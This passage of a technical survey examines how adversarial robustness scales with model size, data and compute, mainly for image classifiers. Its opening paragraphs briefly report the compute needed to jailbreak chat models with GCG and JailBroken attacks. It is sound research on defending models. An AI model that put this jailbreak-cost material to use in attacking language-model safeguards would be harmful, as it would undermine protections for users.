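Howe and colleagues used GCG both to train these classifiers and to test them, so the exponent applies only to resisting a kind of attack the classifiers had seen in training. When they trained with the weaker RandomToken attack, no classifier of any size reached the 10% target against GCG, so they could not estimate an exponent.

The tasks are also easy. Canale required each classifier to get at least 90% of clean inputs right before adversarial training, which excluded the smallest model on IMDB and WordLength. The released data for this analysis doesn't include Helpful or Harmless, where every classifier would have failed the 90% requirement anyway.

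Canale found no earlier paper that measured such a burden directly. The chat-model tests in *Risk Under Pressure* come closest in form, but they measure the attacker's compute. Between the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, the compute needed for a successful attack rose only 2.8-fold with JailBroken, compared with 20-fold for GCG. As powers of model size, these increases have exponents of about 0.4 and 1.1. The low exponent for JailBroken favors the attacker, because the larger model took less compute to break relative to its size. The comparison covers only three sizes and doesn't show how much safety training each would need to reach a fixed level of robustness.

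*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measures how much labelled data and how large a model a defender needs, though it does not include an attacker. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, for example to detect harmful requests. The study trained probes on 20 models from five families, using up to a million labelled examples for each of six datasets. As in adversarial training, larger models made better use of each added example. But at any given model size, more labels could reduce the probe's error only towards a floor. This floor fell as a power law in model size, so a developer who wants an error below one model's floor has to use a larger model.

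Canale's power law has no such floor, since it gives a finite cost for every model size. This doesn't matter at a target of 10%, which every Spam run reached. But if attack success also has a floor for each model size, a much stricter target, such as 0.1%, could be unreachable at any cost for models below a certain size, and an exponent measured at 10% could not show that.

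## Why do robust image classifiers need so much more size and data?

Adversarial training brought the attack success rate below 5% on Howe and colleagues' text classifiers of every size. Image classifiers have improved much more slowly. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 71% in 2023, with far larger networks and millions of extra training images. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attacker may change every pixel of an image but could only add ten tokens to an email.

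A robust classifier must give the right answer for every version of an image that an attacker can produce, which requires a more complicated network. It also cannot rely on faint patterns that predict the label well in ordinary photographs but that an attacker can erase. Learning from the remaining patterns seems to take many more examples.

### A more complicated boundary

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the need for size with two classes of points on a plane. A straight line may separate the classes perfectly. A small square around each point shows how far an attacker can move it. The line cuts through some of these squares, so the attacker can push the points inside them across the line. A robust boundary has to bend around every square, and a small network may be unable to represent such a shape.

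They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. When trained against PGD attacks, the smallest networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made networks of the same size accurate. The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times as wide. It classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but fewer than half when the images were attacked. Their best MNIST network classified more than 89% of attacked images correctly. They expected still larger networks to improve the CIFAR-10 result.

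### Networks with hundreds of layers

ImageNet is a much larger test, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to it early on, and the resulting models resisted single-step attacks. Some models did better on attacked images than on clean ones because the attack used the correct label to construct its changes, and the models learned to identify the label from regularities in those changes.

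Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained against 30-step attacks and tested with 2,000 steps. They allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. However, the attacker had to make the network choose one particular wrong category, picked at random, which is harder than causing any error at all. They then added layers to a ResNet, a common type of image network:

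| Layers | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy with ordinary training. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training.

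Robustness rose steadily with network size, but some training choices had a much larger effect. Making the network about four times as deep added 4.5 points of robustness, while removing clean images from the training of the 152-layer network added 18.3. Xie and Yuille trace the second gain to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images produce different averages, and mixing them spoils the rescaling. With separate averages for each kind, training on both reduced robustness by less than a point.

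The choice of test attack mattered even more. One network trained on a mixture of clean images and ten-step attacks scored 56.6% against a ten-step attack but 3.2% against a 2,000-step one. A comparison of network sizes that used only the short attack could have missed this failure.

### Five times the parameters, or eleven times the images

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks, mostly on CIFAR-10, and varied one factor at a time. Their baseline network, with 36 million parameters, reached 50.8% robust accuracy after training on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images. A network with 186 million parameters reached 52.9%. The smaller network reached 58.4% when they added 500,000 images from another collection.

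A fivefold increase in model size added about two points, and an elevenfold increase in images added more than seven. That difference is large, but the extra images may not explain all of it, because the runs that used them also had larger batches and a different number of training steps.

The extra images had no reliable labels, so an ordinary classifier picked out those that looked most like CIFAR-10's ten classes and labelled them. The best matches are added first and later images are less relevant, which limits how much adding images can help. In one series, 200,000 extra images gave 57.3% robust accuracy, 500,000 gave 59.1% and a million gave 58.9%. Gowal and colleagues describe the increase to a million as harmful, but the 0.2-point drop is no larger than the variation they measured between repeated runs, so it is safer to say that the second half-million images added nothing.

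The shape of the network mattered too. A 46-layer network beat a wider 28-layer one by 0.7 to 1 point, although both took about five hours to train.

Gowal and colleagues then combined the TRADES loss, a smoother activation function and an average of the weights from recent training steps, each of which had added roughly a point by itself. With these changes, a network of 267 million parameters reached 57.2% without extra images and 65.9% with them. The second figure beat the previous record by 6.35 points. The same changes gained 3.27 points at the previous record's network size, so the larger network accounts for about half of the improvement. Increasing the size therefore helped more here than in the baseline comparison, where the network trained on only 50,000 images, though the training setup and the range of sizes also differed.

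Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, addressed the shortage of relevant images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They used it to produce up to 50 million images in the style of CIFAR-10. A network with the same architecture as Gowal and colleagues' largest then reached 70.69%, 13.5 points above the earlier result without extra images. Longer training also contributed to this gain.

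This result is a little surprising because the diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, so it added no new photographs. It presumably helps by supplying many plausible variations on images the classifier would otherwise train on repeatedly. The later record of 73.71% also relies on generated images.

### When extra capacity made things worse

Not every study found that larger networks were more robust. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that widening a network could reduce its robustness. The reason lies in the TRADES loss:

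loss = clean loss + β × (largest change in the predictions that the attack can cause)

The number β sets how much weight training gives to stable predictions relative to accuracy on clean images. With β fixed, Wu and colleagues' wider networks became more accurate on clean images but less stable under attack, and the loss could outweigh the gain. Researchers often choose β on a small network to save time and then reuse it on a large one, which puts the large network at a disadvantage. When Wu and colleagues raised β for wider networks, width helped again, so better tuning largely fixes the problem.

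Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* that adding parameters didn't necessarily improve robustness, and that removing some from the last group of layers could. For a given number of parameters, some ways of distributing them across the network worked better than others.

Neither tuning nor data has overturned this result. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are very large, but their developers increased size and data together and did not test whether a smaller final stage would have done better. Gowal and colleagues' finding that deeper networks do better also suggests that parameter count alone is a poor guide to robustness, so a trend fitted to networks of one shape may not hold for another.

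### ImageNet: recipes first, then scale

Training recipes have affected later ImageNet results by a similarly large amount. Those results aren't comparable with the table above, because they use a limit of 4/255 and count any error as a success for the attacker.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. With the usual training recipe, which heavily distorts and blends the training images, a small transformer reached 28.7% robust accuracy, compared with 35.5% for an older ResNet. Removing most of these distortions, gradually increasing the attack's strength and penalising large weights more strongly raised the transformer's robust accuracy by 13.1 points. Larger models trained with the new recipe reached up to 47.6%.

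A year later, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that heavy distortions could help after all when adversarial training started from a network that was already accurate on clean images. In the paper's experiments, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) benefited from heavy distortions when it started this way, but failed to train with them when it started from random weights.

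Changes to training raised one small ConvNeXt's robust accuracy by about 12 points without increasing its size. Accuracy began at 37.6%, then rose to 42.2% when training started from a network trained on clean images, to 47.5% with heavy distortions added, and to 49.5% with 300 passes through the data instead of 50. In the same study, the best large model beat the best small one by about 6 points, 56.3% to 50.2%.

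Comparisons between model sizes can therefore mislead in either direction. They overstate the benefit of size if large models get a better training recipe than small ones, and they can make size look useless if the recipe suits only small models.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) increased both size and data far beyond this. They trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion images from the web. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on reduced inputs with weak attacks, then used full resolution and stronger attacks for a short final phase. The model reached about 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record. Because the researchers scaled the model and the data together, we can't tell from this result how much each contributed. It does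 show that the slow gains of earlier years had not reached a limit for ImageNet.

### More compute on the same images

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) separated the effect of data from that of compute. Instead of adversarial training, they used "1-Lipschitz" networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. If the correct class leads the others by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can overturn it, so the answer is provably safe. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images with both a correct answer and such a proof. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas an AutoAttack score is an upper bound.

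Prach and Lampert measured changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a limit of 36/255. This limit is much smaller than the usual one for CIFAR-10, so their percentages can't be compared with those of Gowal and colleagues.

Researchers trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Each time they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of passes through them, so total compute stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy. Training longer on a fixed amount of data improved robustness much less, and the gains leveled off.

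After 3,000 passes without distortions, the networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with robust predictions, but still did much worse on new images. These networks therefore had enough capacity to fit this number of images, and the obstacle was generalising to new ones.

This is compatible with Xie and Yuille's suspicion that their 152-layer network was too small to fit the attacked images. They had over 20 times as many images and allowed much larger changes, both of which make the training set harder to fit. Prach and Lampert also expect larger networks to help once there is far more data. When they added up to a million generated images without enlarging their 1-Lipschitz networks, the gains eventually shrank.

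A further experiment suggests why robust classifiers need so many examples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the images vary along them. The first 512 directions contain 98% of the variation, and pictures rebuilt from the remaining 2,560 alone are extremely faint. Yet an ordinary network trained on these faint pictures classified 85% of test images correctly. A robust network reached only 9% even on its own training images, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

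The faint directions are informative, but an attacker can overwrite them with a tiny change to the image. A robust network therefore has to learn from the stronger directions, some of which generalise poorly. When Prach and Lampert kept the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones but removed those in between, the ordinary network still reached 86%, while the robust one fell from 62% to 35%.

Prach and Lampert also suggest why each doubling of the data adds a roughly constant amount. A new image is easier to classify if the training set contains a similar one. In CIFAR-10, the distance to the nearest training image shrinks roughly as n^(−1/28), where n is the number of images. Doubling n therefore brings the nearest image only about 2.4% closer, and halving the distance would take about 270 million times as many images. They estimate that a classifier that copied the label of the nearest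 image would need at least 10^31 images to be robust in this way. Neural networks generalise much better than that, so the argument gives an intuition for the shape of the curve but can't be used to forecast how much data they need.

### What the theorems predict

Several theorems offer possible explanations for why robustness requires such large models and so much data. They make different assumptions, and none predicts the accuracy of a particular network on CIFAR-10.

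Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, considered two classes of points. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. The noise is low enough for a single example to be sufficient to learn an accurate classifier. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by ε, any learning method needs at least about

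n ≈ ε²√d / log d

examples, up to a constant.

Robust classifiers need more data because an attacker can make small mistakes add up. A classifier learned from one example gets the importance of each coordinate slightly wrong. On ordinary inputs, these mistakes mostly cancel out across many coordinates, but an attacker can shift each coordinate in whichever direction makes its mistake worse. Training on more examples makes the mistakes smaller.

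Going from CIFAR-10's images to ImageNet's usual 224 × 224 pixels multiplies the dimension d by 49, but the formula predicts that the required number of examples grows only about fivefold. Doubling ε quadruples that number. A larger network can't reduce the requirement, since the bound applies to every learning method. Real images don't form round clouds, however. The same paper describes a second kind of data, closer to MNIST's black-and-white digits, where a simple rounding step removes the need for extra examples. This may partly explain why MNIST proved so much easier than CIFAR-10.

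Prach and Lampert prove that the need for data can be far worse. In their construction, all but one of the coordinates are +1 or −1, and the label depends on them through a completely arbitrary rule. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign gives the label directly. An ordinary classifier just reads the last coordinate. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, which means seeing nearly every combination of the others. With n examples in d dimensions, its average error under attack is at least

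1/2 − n/2^d

For example, with 50,000 examples and 23 dimensions, the error is at least 49.4%, barely better than guessing, even though a perfect robust classifier exists. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Natural images don't follow arbitrary rules, so the theorem shows only that the problem can be this hard. The experiment with faint directions suggests that CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure, in a milder form.

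Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turn from data to the number of parameters. They ask how smooth a model can be if it fits its training data very closely. Let L be the largest amount by which the output can change per unit of change in the input. A small L protects against attack, because an attacker who can move the input by ε can move the output by at most L × ε. For a model with p parameters that fits n examples in d dimensions, they prove that

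L ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

A model can memorise the labels of n training images with about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million, which is between the parameter counts of Gowal and colleagues' smallest and largest networks. This match is only weak evidence for the formula, because the formula omits constants and the images vary along far fewer than 3,072 independent directions.

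The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's training error is below the level of that noise, and that the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution such as a mixture of Gaussians. The law predicts that quadrupling the number of parameters halves the smallest possible L, and that a model must grow in proportion to the data to keep fitting the data smoothly. It sets a minimum size but doesn't guarantee that a model above the minimum will be robust, especially on new images.

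Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, deal with new images directly. They assume that the two classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. A network with about n × d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can then classify all its training examples robustly. To be robust on new examples as well, however, the network may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d:

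p ≥ exp(c × d), for some constant c > 0

This can happen even when a straight line (or its equivalent in d dimensions) separates the classes and ordinary classification is easy. If the data vary along only k directions, with k much smaller than d, a network whose size is exponential in k is enough. Images probably have this structure, but Li and colleagues prove that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case.

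This theorem fits the common observation that networks can become robust on their training images but remain vulnerable on test images. It implies that enlarging a network beyond what it needs to fit the training set could improve test robustness very slowly. But the theorem is a worst-case result that holds for some distributions meeting its conditions, and photographs may be much easier to classify robustly than data from those distributions.

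All four results describe how the required model size or amount of data grows with the dimension of the data. Researchers who scale up a classifier usually keep the dimension fixed and want to know how quickly accuracy rises, which the theorems don't predict. The theorems also don't imply that robust accuracy must stop below 100%. Li et al. and Prach and Lampert both assume that a perfectly robust classifier exists, and find that reaching it can require an impractically large model or dataset.

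### Random changes are not worst-case attacks

A 2025 study appears to show a much stronger effect of size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They fitted the line

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

According to this line, attacks succeed about 34% of the time against a model with 100 million parameters and 21% of the time against one with a billion. Ten times as much training data lowers the rate by only 3.2 points. Larger models tend to be trained on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together. In that fit, a tenfold increase in size accounted for 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data accounted for less than half a point.

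These "attacks" are random changes in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, manipulated objects, common corruptions and artistic renderings of the same subject. None of them involves searching for a change that fools the model being tested. Suppose 1% of the changes an attacker may make would cause an error. A random change would fail 99% of the time, but an attacker who can search needs to find only one that works. A larger model could reduce that 1% to 0.1% and look ten times as robust to random changes, while an attacker with a good search would still succeed every time.

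Zimmerli and colleagues call their attacks "black-box" because they need no access to the model's weights. AutoAttack's Square Attack doesn't need the weights either, but it searches for changes to an image that fool the model, which their attacks do not. The 13.4-point trend therefore measures how well models cope with unusual images, which matters in practice but is a different property from worst-case robustness.

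The study also doesn't show whether size matters more than data, because the 36 models differ in architecture, training method and image quality as well. DINOv2, a family trained on 142 million carefully selected images, includes the model with the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did nearly as well. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest testing gradient-based attacks to see whether the trends hold.

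## What do the fitted scaling laws for image classifiers predict?

The theorems about robust learning don't predict how quickly a classifier's robust accuracy rises with scale. Two groups have tried to measure this by training hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 and fitting formulas to the results. Debenedetti and colleagues obtained a curve that rises very slowly and has no upper limit, while Bartoldson and colleagues obtained one that levels off near 90%. The two curves imply similar gains over the next few orders of magnitude of compute. The groups disagree about the limit mainly because they used different formulas.

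### A power law from 320 networks

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets, the most common type of network in work on CIFAR-10 robustness, with between 36 and 266 million parameters. They also varied the attacks used in training, from one step to as many as ten, and trained some networks four times as long as others. Some networks trained on a million generated images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000. The runs spanned a hundredfold range of compute.

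They divided that range into 19 bins, took the run with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

accuracy (%) = 50.86 × (FLOPs)^0.01

with an R² of 0.76, which means that the curve accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among those best runs. The constant 50.86 matches the measured accuracies if compute is in trillions of operations, but comparisons between two budgets don't depend on the unit.

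Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, so a network at 70% would rise to about 71.6%. Going from 70% to 90%, a factor of 1.286, takes 1.286^100, or roughly 10^11, times as much compute. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95, so the tenfold increase in compute that adds 1.6 points of accuracy also multiplies emissions by about nine.

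The figure of 10^11 is very imprecise, because any exponent between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01. Reaching 90% takes about 20 million times as much compute if the exponent is 0.015, and about 7 × 10^21 times as much if it is 0.005. Even a 20-million-fold increase is impractical for a classifier of tiny photographs, so the rounding doesn't change the conclusion that compute alone won't reach 90%.

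Because the formula has no plateau, its predictions pass 100% at about 3 × 10^15 times the compute of a 70% network. The formula must fail before that point, but the fit doesn't show where.

The slope is also uncertain. With an exponent of 0.01, accuracy rises by less than three points over the hundredfold range of compute. For one of their recipes, Debenedetti and colleagues copied a published network that had scored 63.58%, but their version scored only 59.92%, even though they checked their code and settings carefully. That unexplained gap is larger than the entire rise they were trying to measure. They also had no repeated runs, so they couldn't calculate confidence intervals.

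The best of the 320 networks that Debenedetti and colleagues trained reached 60.14% robust accuracy. By a rough count, the record network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained used about 25 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive of those runs. The fitted growth rate would put such a network at about 62%, but it scored 73.71%. Much of the difference must come from the recipe, especially the data, since none of the 320 networks had more than a million extra images. Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a separate model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. The most useful settings were whether it used generated images, the loss function and the number of parameters. With generated images, the choice of loss function mattered less and size mattered more. The curve therefore describes how robust accuracy grew with compute for a particular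 set of recipes, and a better recipe can put a network far above it.

### Varying size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of those images, and kept the rest of the training recipe nearly constant. They used eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, and training sets of 5 to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has far too few photographs for this, so all the images came from generative models. Each network saw almost every image only once.

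They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Both sets are run through a network trained to recognise photographs, and the network's internal activity is recorded. The FID is the distance between the two sets of recordings, based on their averages and on how the recorded values vary together. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the generated images match the real ones on these statistics. Because the FID compares whole sets, a single odd image has little effect on it.

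The researchers controlled the FID partly by changing how many steps a diffusion model took to turn noise into an image. Five steps gave poor images with an FID of 35.54, and 20 steps lowered the FID to 1.82. The best of their three generators reached 1.65.

Each network was tested with a 40-step PGD attack because AutoAttack takes much more compute. Accuracy under this attack tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so the scaling laws overpredict leaderboard scores by about a point.

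### The formula with image quality

Of the three formulas they fitted, the one they call Approach 2 produces the forecast of a plateau near 90%. It has the same terms as the language-model law introduced earlier, for size, data and irreducible error, but two of its constants now depend on image quality:

loss = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

B′ = B × (1 + FID)^ζ

E′ = E × (1 + FID)^ε

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28.

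Because ε is positive, lower-quality images raise the irreducible error E′, from 0.48 for perfect images to 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 and 0.74 at an FID of 14.26. Because ζ is negative, they also shrink B′, the part of the loss that more images can remove, so adding more of them helps less.

The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. If all those images had an FID of 1.65, its predicted loss would be about 0.695, the sum of 0.059 from the size term, 0.075 from the data term and 0.561 from irreducible error. Scaling up the network and its data could not remove the irreducible error, which is more than four-fifths of the total.

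Bartoldson and colleagues first used 40 runs on the best images to estimate the formula's parameters A, B, E, α and β. They then held these fixed and used three poorer sets of images to estimate ε and ζ. The formula accurately predicted losses on two sets of images that were not used in the fit, but its predictions were inaccurate for the poorest images, which had an FID of 35.54.

The fit also excludes networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that were trained on more than 10 million good images, because they underfitted and had higher losses than the formula predicted. These criteria remove 12 of the 40 runs on the best images. Putting the excluded runs back changes the constants only slightly, with E rising from 0.48 to 0.49.

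### How to divide the compute

To find the best use of a budget, one also needs to know what a network of a given size takes to train. For these WideResNets, Bartoldson and colleagues found

FLOPs ≈ 7822 × N × D

and the rule was never off by more than 1% in over 9,000 observations. The usual rule for language models is 6 × N × D, where D counts tokens. Two things explain the much larger number. A step of adversarial training takes 27 forward passes' worth of compute instead of three. And an image network applies each of its parameters at many positions across the picture, so one forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter, compared with about two per token in a language model.

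With a fixed compute budget, doubling the size of the network means halving the number of training images. The split is best when moving a little compute from one to the other would no longer lower the loss. Because α and β are almost equal, the best size and the best number of images grow at almost the same rate, as FLOPs^0.48 and FLOPs^0.52 respectively. With 100 times the compute, the best network is about 9 times as large and is trained on about 11 times as many images.

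Missing this optimum by a moderate amount does little harm. A network half the optimal size can reach the same loss by training on more images, which takes about 10% more training compute. It then uses half as much compute each time it runs, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer it.

### Did the law's advice work?

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to beat the earlier record of 70.69% robust accuracy, held by a network from Wang, Pang and colleagues with 267 million parameters. All three of Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas implied that this network was too large for the compute used to train it and had trained on too few images. They therefore used the same amount of compute to train a network of 79 million parameters, which allowed them to use more than three times as many images. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point higher than the larger network. Among the networks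 they tried with that amount of compute, larger ones had lower robust accuracy, as the law predicts.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the better split, because the smaller network had up to 300 million different generated images to draw on, some of slightly better quality, while the earlier one had 50 million. The gain is also smaller against the best network of the time, a modified WideResNet from 2023 that RobustBench lists at 71.07%. Still, the smaller network has 79 million parameters and was trained on hundreds of millions of good images, and the researchers had excluded runs of that kind from the fit. Its success is therefore a fairly demanding test of the advice to train smaller networks on more data.

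The 366-million-parameter network that set the record of 73.71% took an estimated 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs to train, nearly six times as much as the largest run in the main fit. Its predicted loss of 0.695 corresponds to an accuracy of 73.6% under PGD, or roughly 72.6% under AutoAttack. The network did about a point better than the AutoAttack prediction, possibly because its training data included some real CIFAR-10 photographs.

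These results support using the law to predict the results of training runs that use several times as much compute as those in the fit. Its forecast of a plateau requires a much longer extrapolation.

### From loss to a plateau near 90%

The formula predicts a loss, so Bartoldson and colleagues needed a way to turn losses into accuracies. They plotted one against the other for networks trained on their best images and fitted a straight line:

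robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The line fits the observed networks with an R² of 0.98. At a loss of 0.48, the irreducible error for perfect images, the line gives an accuracy of 89.8%, hence the plateau "near 90%".

However, no one has images with an FID of zero. With the best images in the study, which have an FID of 1.65, the irreducible error is 0.56 and the plateau falls to about 84%. The formula thus predicts that networks trained on the images available in 2024 would level off about six points short of 90%, and that closing the gap would require better generators.

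The approach to the plateau is slow. Each tenfold increase in compute, if spent in the best way, closes about 24% of the remaining distance. The following estimates apply the published constants and the accuracy line to budgets that nobody has tried:

| Robust accuracy under PGD | FLOPs needed with images at FID 1.65 | FLOPs needed with perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^20 |
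| 80% | 7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^21 |
| 85% | out of reach | 3 × 10^24 |
| 88% | out of reach | 10^28 |
| 89% | out of reach | 10^31 |

The compute needed to reach 80% depends heavily on image quality. It would be about four times that of the 2024 record with perfect images (an FID of zero), but almost 5,000 times with the best images in the study. Improving the image generator could therefore help far more than adding compute, if the formula's quality terms hold down to an FID of zero.

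Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at around 90%, based on a study with three people. They estimate that reaching it would take about 10^30 FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times the compute of their record network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

The estimate of 10^30 FLOPs is as sensitive to rounding as the earlier one of 10^11. A tiny change in a plateau's height greatly changes the compute needed to reach a given point just below it. The published value of E, 0.48, could have been rounded from anything between 0.475 and 0.485. Over that range, the compute needed for 89% runs from about 5 × 10^29 to 4 × 10^33 FLOPs. With E at exactly 0.48, 10^30 FLOPs gives 88.7%, and the curve never reaches 90%. The estimate is best taken to mean that the 2024 methods cannot practically be scaled to human level.

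At smaller compute budgets, the two groups' laws nearly agree. Starting from the record of 73.71%, the growth rate in Debenedetti and colleagues' power law adds 1.7 points for the next tenfold increase in compute, while Approach 2 adds 2.4 points with images of the same quality. Both predict about 80% at 10^25 FLOPs, but by 10^30 the power law reaches 90% and is still climbing, while Approach 2 reaches 83% and has nearly levelled off. The agreement at 10^25 is partly luck, because the power law's exponent is coarsely rounded, but it means that results from the networks trained so far could not distinguish the two laws.

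### What the plateau rests on

The predicted plateau depends on the constant E′, the irreducible part of the loss, and no network has come close to a loss that low. By the fitted formula, the largest run on the best images had a loss of about 0.73, of which E′ made up 0.56. The researchers inferred this split from the slowdown in improvement, but improvement also slows along a curve that has no floor. The estimate of E′ therefore depends on the shape assumed for the rest of the curve.

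The paper's Approaches 1 and 2 give incompatible forecasts. Approach 1 ignores the separate effects of model size and data, and fits a power law with no constant term to the lowest loss that any run achieved at each level of compute. For images from a generator called PFGM++, with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs. Approach 2 predicts that no amount of compute could bring the loss for the same images below 0.56.

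Approach 3 is a more complicated version of Approach 2, which the researchers devised to include even the poorest images:

loss = A/N^α + (B/D + (Q × FID)^(κ/β))^β + E′

In this formula, poor image quality limits how much additional data can help. When D is small, B/D is the larger of the two terms inside the outer brackets, and more images reduce the loss. When D is very large, the term containing the FID is larger, and more images of the same quality barely reduce the loss. With the published constants for PFGM++ images, this term adds about 0.07 to the loss even with infinite data, on top of an E′ of 0.55.

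| | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images used in the fit | one quality at a time | four of the seven qualities | all seven qualities |
| Best size grows as FLOPs to the power of (PFGM++) | 0.56 | 0.48 | varies with the budget |
| Best number of images grows as FLOPs to the power of (PFGM++) | 0.43 | 0.52 | varies with the budget |
| Loss at 10^25 FLOPs (PFGM++) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
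| The same as robust accuracy | 88% | 80% | 79% |
| Plateau with PFGM++ images | none | 84% | 79% |
| Plateau with perfect images | no prediction | 90% | 87% |

The accuracies in the table come from applying the same straight line to each loss. Bartoldson and colleagues say that all three approaches lead to similar conclusions. That is fair for how to divide a budget between size and data, the question they most wanted to answer, but not for the limit. Approach 1's predicted accuracy is already eight points above Approach 2's at 10^25 FLOPs, and it keeps rising. A straight line on logarithmic axes, drawn from the largest fitted runs through Approach 1's forecast loss of 0.50, would reach a loss of about 0.33 at 10^30 FLOPs, or about 100% accuracy.

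Approaches 2 and 3 both predict a plateau, but their agreement adds little independent support because both include a constant and their formulas are the same for perfect images. Approach 1's forecast doesn't rule out a plateau. A power law without a constant can fit a curve well over a limited range even if the curve later levels off, and Approach 1 uses only the best run at each budget, so it has less information about how size and data separately affect the loss. The argument for the constant would be much stronger with independent evidence that some attacked images can't be classified correctly, which the human study was meant to provide.

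The conversion from loss to accuracy is also a weak point. The straight line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must bend below the observed losses. If it starts to bend before the loss falls to 0.48, perfect images and unlimited compute would give less than 89.8% accuracy, even if E is exactly right. An error of 0.01 in E would move the plateau by about 0.75 points in either direction.

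A larger training run could distinguish between the formulas at far less than 10^30 FLOPs. At the compute of the 2024 record, the predictions of Approaches 1 and 2 differ by less than a percentage point, too little to choose between them. At 10^23 FLOPs, about 70 times as much, a rough extrapolation gives 82% for Approach 1 and 77% for Approach 2. A run of that size would be expensive, but it would test the plateau directly rather than by extrapolation from smaller networks.

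### Does the 2024 record still stand?

As of April 2026, the record network ranked first on RobustBench. Only MeanSparse, which builds on that network, had a higher AutoAttack score, but it ranked second because it scored lower under tailored attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, lists MeanSparse as the most robust because it ranks classifiers by AutoAttack score alone.

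The newest of the 98 robust networks in Bunzel's copy of this leaderboard date from 2024, so the list may have missed later work. Holding first place for two years therefore isn't strong evidence that progress has stopped.

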